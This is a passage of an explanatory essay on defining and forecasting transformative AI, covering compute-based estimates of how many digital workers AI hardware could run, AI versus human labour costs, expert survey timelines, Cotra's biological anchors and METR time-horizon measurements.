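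The harder step was deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, assuming a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought.

Epoch AI checked this against tests by METR, which measures how well AI agents complete long tasks. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's chips could supply enough tokens for only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

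Earlier forecasters often divided a company's compute by an estimate of the computation in a human brain. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for each brain, OpenAI's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day would run only about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of the median. Epoch AI gives the difference as about 500-fold, which does not match its own figures.

| Basis of the comparison | What one worker uses in a day | Workers on OpenAI's hardware in 2025 |
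|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | About 80 million |
| METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Computation in a human brain | 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | About 100,000 |

The two token counts differ because GPT-5 reads files, tries things and corrects its mistakes, which takes far more tokens than a programmer's thinking would. In other work, such as translating a document, GPT-5 can use far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would.

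The estimate from the brain is not based on how GPT-5 works. On Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 uses between 10<sup>16</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to complete an hour-long software task, while a brain would perform 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> in an hour. The model may need less because a brain also has to run a body and learn from what it sees, or the brain estimate may be too high. For a definition about work, it is better to measure the computation that finished tasks take. Brain comparisons are more useful for predicting systems that nobody has built yet, because those systems have no finished tasks to measure.

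Epoch AI counted only capacity for tasks that GPT-5 could already do, so OpenAI could not have filled 7 million jobs. Running more copies of a model does not give it abilities it lacks, such as remembering last week's meeting. If models gained the missing abilities, 7 million digital workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but a tiny addition to the global workforce. They would make a much greater difference in a small field. The leading AI companies together employ roughly 10,000 people, so millions of digital AI researchers could change the pace of AI research even if they had little effect on most other occupations.

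### What an hour of work costs

Epoch AI used the same software tasks to compare prices. A programmer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging. At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 would do the same task for $1 to $10. Even the most expensive run would cost a fifth as much as the cheapest programmer.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, found much higher prices for harder tasks. He used a METR chart of how models' time horizons grow with spending. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, in this case 50%. A human engineer on the chart cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 for work that would take a human an hour, but the price rose steeply near the limit of what each could do. By the same measure,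 GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, and still failed half the time. Ord warned that METR had only estimated OpenAI's prices and that the true ones might be several times lower. He still saw moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance was rising exponentially, which would put practical use further and further behind the headline results.

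A more detailed analysis, linked in the discussion of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion. Ord had divided the budget a model needs to reach its horizon by the length of that horizon. But the budget has to be large enough for the longest tasks in the test, so he was in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by an hour and a half. When models succeeded at tasks near their horizon, the computing typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share had not risen across model generations. The 3% may be too low, since models probably succeed most often at tasks that are cheap for them. Even so, the criticism seems right about typical tasks. Ord's figures are a better guide to what a buyer pays for the last bit of a model's performance.

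Prices at the limit of a model's ability also fall quickly. Epoch AI replied to Ord that his comparison included only models that were the best available at release, so it could not show how cheap the same performance later became. According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, o3's $350 would fall to $39 after one year and about $4 after two. A system may therefore first do a task at an impractical price and reach price parity a year or two later. Test results that leave out the price can't distinguish these two dates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators publish what their tests cost to run.

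Parity can also depend on how much is spent on the job. METR (2026) compared people with AI agents at the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then ran several agents on the problem and estimated an "expenditure horizon" for each, the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 made no real progress, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. A company with $1,000 to spend might do best with one of the newer agents, while a company with $20,000 would do better to hire people, because the agents soon run out of improvements. In most runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost, so the price of tokens alone would have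 left out most of it.

Whether AI costs more than people depends on how much work the money buys, not just on the size of the bill. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*, describes firms that spend more on agents than on staff, and quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that computing costs are "far beyond the costs of the employees" on Catanzaro's team. If an engineer who earns $200,000 a year spends another $300,000 on agents, the firm is paying as much as it would for two and a half engineers, so the spending is worthwhile if the firm gets more work than two and a half engineers would do without agents.

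### How far capacity has grown

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers assumed that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s for all purposes by the end of 2025, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. OpenAI split its compute that year about equally between running models and research, including training. Half of the total is about 870,000, which by the same method would support nearly 13 million workers.

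Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. If these four developers and OpenAI each used half their chips to run models, and got as much work from each chip as Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, together they could have run about 45 million digital workers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Anyone forecasting the number of copies should therefore specify whether they are counting one developer's chips or everyone's.

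Capacity has kept growing in 2026. The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. At that rate, 7 million workers would become 32 million within a year, compared with 18 million at the slower rate.

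Memory is especially important for agents because they work from long records of what they have read and done. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the stored record as well as the model, and each user has a different record. The longer the records, the fewer users a rack can serve. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI calculated how much text Kimi K2.6 could produce on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Kimi scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The right-hand column converts the output into a number of workers by assuming that Kimi would need as many tokens as GPT-5 for an hour's work.

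| Input per request | Output per second | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (ordinary use) | 20 billion tokens | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (a typical coding agent) | 6 billion tokens | 65 million to 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens (a long agent session) | 500 million tokens | 5 million to 54 million |

These numbers are high partly because they are based on chips that do this work all day and nothing else. The differences between the rows are more informative. The same chips can do forty times as much work when the requests are short, so a count based on customer-service questions would greatly overstate how many software engineers or lawyers the hardware could replace.

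### Shortages and physical work

The number of copies affects the price, because buyers compete for them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while its rough indicators of demand are growing about tenfold. At those rates, demand would almost triple relative to supply every year. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If the shortage continues, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models that need less hardware.

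Limited hardware complicates price parity. A model might do a lawyer's $200 task with $10 of computing. But if there are only enough chips to run a thousand copies, law firms will bid against one another until the price is close to $200, and most human lawyers will keep their work. The model meets the parity condition at $10 a task but could not replace the profession at that price. A definition can account for this by requiring parity at a stated scale, such as when AI does a tenth of all the work in an occupation.

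Companies are trying to relieve the shortage with more chips, but Epoch AI doubts that the leading developers can keep up their recent growth for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their use every year while the world total tripled, they would be using about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and it would have to more than double annually to sustain fourfold growth. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. If so, AI would have to start transforming the economy before there were enough chips to complete the transformation.

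Physical work would require robots as well as chips. Karnofsky's imaginary system was a remote worker, and METR's tasks all take place on a computer. A developer can copy software in minutes, but a factory has to build every robot from motors, sensors and batteries. The price of the work has to include the cost of the robot. A $100,000 robot that works 20,000 hours before it wears out adds $5 to the cost of each hour, before repairs and electricity. If there is only enough work to keep it busy for 2,000 hours, it adds $50. A robot might therefore reach price parity in a warehouse that runs day and night many years before it does in a private home, even if the same model controls the robots in both.

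## Turning the definition into a forecast with a date

Forecasting transformative AI requires turning its definition into a question with a date. The forecast can change by years depending on whether robots count, how low the price must be, or whether anyone has to use the system. The wording of the question can also change the forecast, even when the event stays the same.

### One event with two dates

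The best evidence on how a definition's wording affects forecasts comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A question about the full automation of labour, which 774 answered, set the threshold at the point when unaided machines can carry out every occupation "better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

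The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation a 50% chance by 2116.

These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. Anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should therefore give full automation at least the same chance by then, but the researchers' combined answers put full automation later. A similar gap appeared in 2022 and in the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

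| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap looks to them like a framing effect, in which people answer equivalent questions differently. But the questions also differed in presentation. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the full automation question, respondents had estimated dates for four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made them more cautious about the rest.

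In an earlier preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or they may have taken full automation to require adoption, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make the second mistake when they describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment. The question explicitly excluded deployment, so the 69 years are not an estimate of how long employers would take to adopt AI.

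The survey's forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. All respondents read the same definition of HLMI, but half gave the years by which it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave its probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. People who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. To combine these answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047, which is the survey's well-known date.

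Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. At that pace, the median time left to reach human-level performance was 19 years. That is much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for full automation, which is some reason to take the earlier date more seriously. But the projection covers separate areas of AI and doesn't account for any acceleration.

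### A later survey with a different judge

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey conducted since 2023 in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is more useful for dates. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events).

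The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. This definition leaves out physical work and allows a much higher price than HLMI. Yet the experts' median date was 2050, three years later than the HLMI date from the 2023 survey. Different people answered the two surveys, so the comparison does not show that opinion has shifted towards a later date. The LEAP question also requires a product on the market, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible.

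The 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance that it would arrive by 2065. AGI becomes 50% likely overall when its conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the probabilities for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the panel's separate medians as one person's opinions. But comparing the unadjusted 2050 date with unconditional forecasts would make the panel's forecast seem several years earlier than it was.

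For the purposes of the question, AGI exists once more than half of the panellists agree that it does. This rule ensures a verdict, though the panellists may not all apply the same standard. A footnote to the article describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system exceeds *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, and doesn't mention price. A system could meet the detailed criteria years before it met this description.

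Questions about votes are also easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) discusses an earlier result that the institute had presented as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert certain that exactly 23 panellists in 100 would choose it would also answer 23%, while seeing no chance of a majority. The institute corrected its wording after critics objected.

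### Karnofsky's 10% and Cotra's 2052

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast relied on judgement rather than a detailed model. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, or by 2036. Since 10% was a minimum, the forecast is compatible with a much higher probability. It is also difficult to refute, because if the true chance was 10%, transformative AI would fail to arrive by 2036 nine times out of ten.

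Cotra's 2020 draft report used a more explicit method, called biological anchors, to estimate when a developer could afford to train a model that would transform the economy if many copies of it were at work.

1. Estimate how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra based her estimates on biology. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in its first 30 years. At the other extreme, the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors may have performed about 10<sup>41</sup>. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these, which start with a neural network about as powerful as a brain and work out how much training it would need. The result is a wide range of possible requirements, each with a probability.
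2. Reduce the requirement over time, since better algorithms need less compute. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years.
3. Estimate the future price of compute. She expected this to halve about every two and a half years.
4. Estimate what a developer would spend. She assumed $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the world's largest national economy.

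The chance that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the total probability of all the compute requirements that fit that year's budget. Suppose training would take 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP with the methods of 2020. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, roughly the price at the time, it would cost $10<sup>17</sup>, more than a thousand times the world's annual output. If algorithmic efficiency and FLOP per dollar both double every two and a half years, the cost falls to about $1.5 trillion by 2040 and $95 billion by 2045. With a budget of one per cent of a $30 trillion economy, or $300 billion, training would become affordable between those dates. Cotra did this calculation for the full range of requirements and got a median of 2052.

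In 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036. Part of the change came from new evidence about AI progress, and part came from picturing a somewhat lower bar, a system able to automate AI research, which could then bring about the rest of the transformation. In a published discussion in November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years for AI that could do 99% of existing fully remote jobs. Two other forecasters in the discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, gave 4 and 40 years, a tenfold difference even though all three were using the same definition.

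The forecasts of 2016 and 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 500 times as much computation as a brain performs in its first 30 years, but the economy did not start growing ten times faster. The lowest biological estimate, to which Cotra gave little weight, was therefore too low in its simplest form.

In other respects, AI has progressed faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, but AI experts did too. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. In the LEAP survey, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. By May 8, before the survey had closed,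 METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was mostly right about tests related to AI research. But accuracy over one year is weak evidence that a forecast of a date decades away will be right, especially when the long-term question also covers prices, robots or adoption, which the short-term tests leave out.

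### Ten steps to less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten estimates to reach the far lower probability in their title, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%.

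The contest defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for no more than roughly what human workers cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must already be in use at scale by 2043. They set the price limit at $25 an hour, including running the AI, any robot body it needs and a share of the training. The limit was deliberately generous, since it exceeded what about 90% of the world's workers earned.

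The requirement is still very hard to meet. On their reading, vehicles that automated every driving job would not meet it. Neither would an AI that was as intelligent as a person, advised governments and wrote best-selling books, but needed too much computing power to be affordable.

Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The right-hand column shows the product of all the probabilities up to that point.

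| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
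| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The price step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times the figure Cotra used. They also judged the computers of 2023 to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. If AI needed as much computation as a brain, computers would still be about a thousand times too inefficient. But they were very uncertain how much AI would need, and gave an 80% chance that it was between one ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much.

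By 2025, GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, which suggests that comparisons with the brain can greatly overstate the cost of particular tasks. This doesn't show that the step will succeed, because the essay's price limit applies to nearly all work.

Removing steps from the calculation gives a rough idea of what a looser definition would yield.

| Steps in the calculation | Chance by 2043 |
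|---|---|
| All ten | 0.4% |
| All except robots | 0.7% |
| All except price | 2.5% |
| All except price and robots | 4.2% |
| All except price, robots and mass production of chips and power | 9% |

The last version is close to a capability-based definition limited to cognitive work, because it only requires a developer to build such a system, however expensive it is and however few copies can run. Its probability is more than twenty times that of the original, even though the estimates for the remaining steps haven't changed.

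However, dropping a conditional step gives only a rough answer, because other estimates depend on it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of expanding chip production on the assumption that AGI already cost less than $25 an hour. A more expensive AGI might need many more chips, which would make sufficient production less likely. But they also set the risks of regulation and war high because they imagined machines about to replace most workers. Expensive systems that couldn't do physical work might provoke less resistance. A forecaster using the looser definition would need to re-estimate the remaining steps, and the result could be higher or lower than 4.2%.

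Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated a complaint: "Any framework that multiplies ten probabilities together is almost fated to produce low odds." If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. They replied that a low answer is correct if every step is necessary and each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. They believed that they had met both conditions. For instance, they assumed that factories and power stations would be built much faster in a world that already had AGI.

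Critics in an online discussion doubted that the steps were separate requirements. One compared the calculation to adding five random scores, each equally likely to fall above or below its average. There is only about a 3% chance that all five are above average, but a 50% chance that their total is, because a high score can compensate for a low one. Similarly, very efficient software could compensate for disappointing chips. The critic later acknowledged that the price step allows for this, because it combines a range of software needs with a range of hardware. But this makes it less clear what the separate steps for algorithms and learning measure, and the calculation may count some of the same uncertainty twice.

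The critic also questioned whether AGI must learn faster than humans. People can learn most physical skills within ten years, developers can train thousands of copies in parallel, and the deadline was 20 years away. AI that automated research first could also help design the robots, chips and training methods that the later steps require. Sanders answered that AGI arriving in 2038 would have only four years to learn nearly every human job, and that parallel copies help less when learning depends on slow experience in the real world. His main example was self-driving cars, for which companies had spent billions of dollars on fleets and human supervisors because simulations were not realistic enough.

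Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, as Sanders said, but the product is the chance of transformative AGI only if every step is necessary. If AI researchers made of software could solve the robot problem quickly, for example, 60% would be too low for that step, and the low price of research might matter more than the price of every other kind of work. The essay makes a good case that cheap automation of nearly everything requires much more than clever software. Its figure of 0.4% is much less well supported, and it has little bearing on definitions that a system could meet without robots.

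### Recent forecasts

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Full AGI, he says, covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

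Legg's wording has varied. *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, by Gary Marcus, quotes him defining AGI as "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can usually do. Marcus considers this a subtle redefinition that "dramatically moves the goal posts" from the meaning the two had discussed the year before. This definition is less demanding than one that requires the abilities of exceptional people.

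*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" would check whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Legg would count such an achievement towards full AGI, not minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's schedule would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's forecast, counted from 2026, ends no later than 2029, so their dates for full AGI are at least a year apart even though their headline forecasts are similar.

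Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast a narrower event, the arrival of an "Automated Coder". This happens when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The condition compares the value of AI with that of the engineers, so AI can meet it without doing everything they do. A company that would lose 80% of its output without AI and 50% without its engineers would keep the AI, even though the engineers were still doing valuable work.

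To date this event, the forecasters must also decide what time horizon it requires. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate from three years to one year of human work, at 80% reliability. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, going from one year to three takes about six months, so revising the requirement can move the forecast date as much as real progress can. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to their milestone. They now also use AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers.

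Metaculus, a forecasting website, requires AGI to meet four conditions, one of which involves assembling a model car. Its median forecast was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median was still 2033 in February 2026, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. 80,000 Hours thinks the definition is not great. One difficulty is that a system could do every office job and still fail because it couldn't physically assemble the car.

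| Forecaster | Event | Price condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | None | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | None | Two to three years from 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | A leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI | Part of the company's choice | Median of mid-2028, as of April 2026 |
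| Metaculus | One system meets four conditions, including physical assembly | None | 50% by 2033, as of February 2026 |
| LEAP experts | A commercial system outperforms the 90th percentile at nearly all non-physical work | Up to five times human cost | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines could do every task better than people | Cheaper than people | 50% by 2047 |

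The dates in these rows differ partly because the definitions differ, so the spread isn't simply a disagreement about how quickly AI will improve. But Hassabis and the LEAP experts both focus on cognitive work, and their dates are still about 20 years apart.

In their April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. This happened under several definitions, so changes in wording are unlikely to explain the whole trend. But there are no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's accuracy against, and many forecasters read the same evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasters would be. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of dates and to set triggers for reconsidering their plans. One possible trigger is AI completing, without human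 help, software projects that take several weeks, which a government can act on without deciding whether the system counts as AGI.

### A checklist for the question

A forecast cannot be graded fairly unless its terms are defined. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), criticises the latest *State of AI Report* on these grounds. The report's publisher grades its predictions each year, and gave the previous ten two successes, five partial successes and three failures. But "AGI 2027" has no definition, so supporters and critics could both claim to have been right.

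The examples in the right-hand column below form one complete question.

| Choice | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The work, the year it comes from, the human standard and the required reliability | AI can do, unaided, 90% of the 2025 tasks in 20 named office occupations, weighted by pay, as well and as reliably as the median professional |
| Price | The limit, the costs it includes and how much work AI can do at that price | It costs no more than the 2025 median wage after inflation, including failed attempts and checking, with enough capacity for a tenth of the work in each occupation |
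| Ability or adoption | Whether employers must use the system, and whether legal bans matter | Ability is enough, even where the law prevents employers from using it |
| Judge | Who decides, on what evidence, and what happens if the evidence is missing | Three labour economists, chosen in advance, decide by majority after blind trials, and cancel the question if nobody runs the trials |
| Deadline | The last date, and any events that would cancel or delay the question | The system must exist by December 31, 2035, with no extension for wars, recessions or regulation |

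## Judging whether present systems meet the definition

In September 2026, two AI industry leaders announced that AGI had arrived, but neither said how to check the claim. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Franzen reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing that day with "Welcome to the AGI era". Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived."

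The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game, and found that no test is generally accepted. These include Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid to do, and the Wozniak coffee test, which asks whether it can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for some of the older tests, including Turing's.

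The available scores for Astra were uneven. It got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a similar pattern on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

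Several specialists rejected the AGI claim. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offered to "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought the question couldn't be answered yet, because AGI has no stable definition to measure a system against. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term, told Musser that Astra only did faster what Goertzel could do alone, and that it lacked a creative spark. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

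These objections matter less for transformative AI. A system that fails at a child's puzzle can still do a bookkeeper's job, and one that only does familiar work faster could transform the economy if it did enough of that work cheaply. Karnofsky's 2016 definition is also easier to check than "AGI" because it specifies which work counts and roughly what that work may cost, though each available test covers only part of the definition.

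### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work AI can do unaided. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success from the time a person would need. The curve has this general form:

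chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>k</sup>)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a *k* of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half and a 95% horizon of about seven minutes. A journalist could truthfully report that this system does either two days' work or seven minutes' work, so a time horizon means little without its success rate.

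A contributor to the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, argues that users need a higher success rate when mistakes are serious or hard to notice. Programmers can often test code and undo a bad change, so a 50% horizon may be useful to them, but it would be a poor guide to whether AI could steer a ship.

At the task length that marks its 50% horizon, a model may still complete some tasks every time and fail others every time. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the reliable third could delegate them entirely to GPT-5.

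METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the week-long tasks.

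Long horizons are hard to measure. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. Part of the reason is that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its *Time Horizon 1.1* set expected to take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates too.

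In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to see how much errors in the human completion times could matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual models' horizons are less certain than the trend, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon could then be as low as about 17 hours or as high as 92.

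Equal multiples of human time may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

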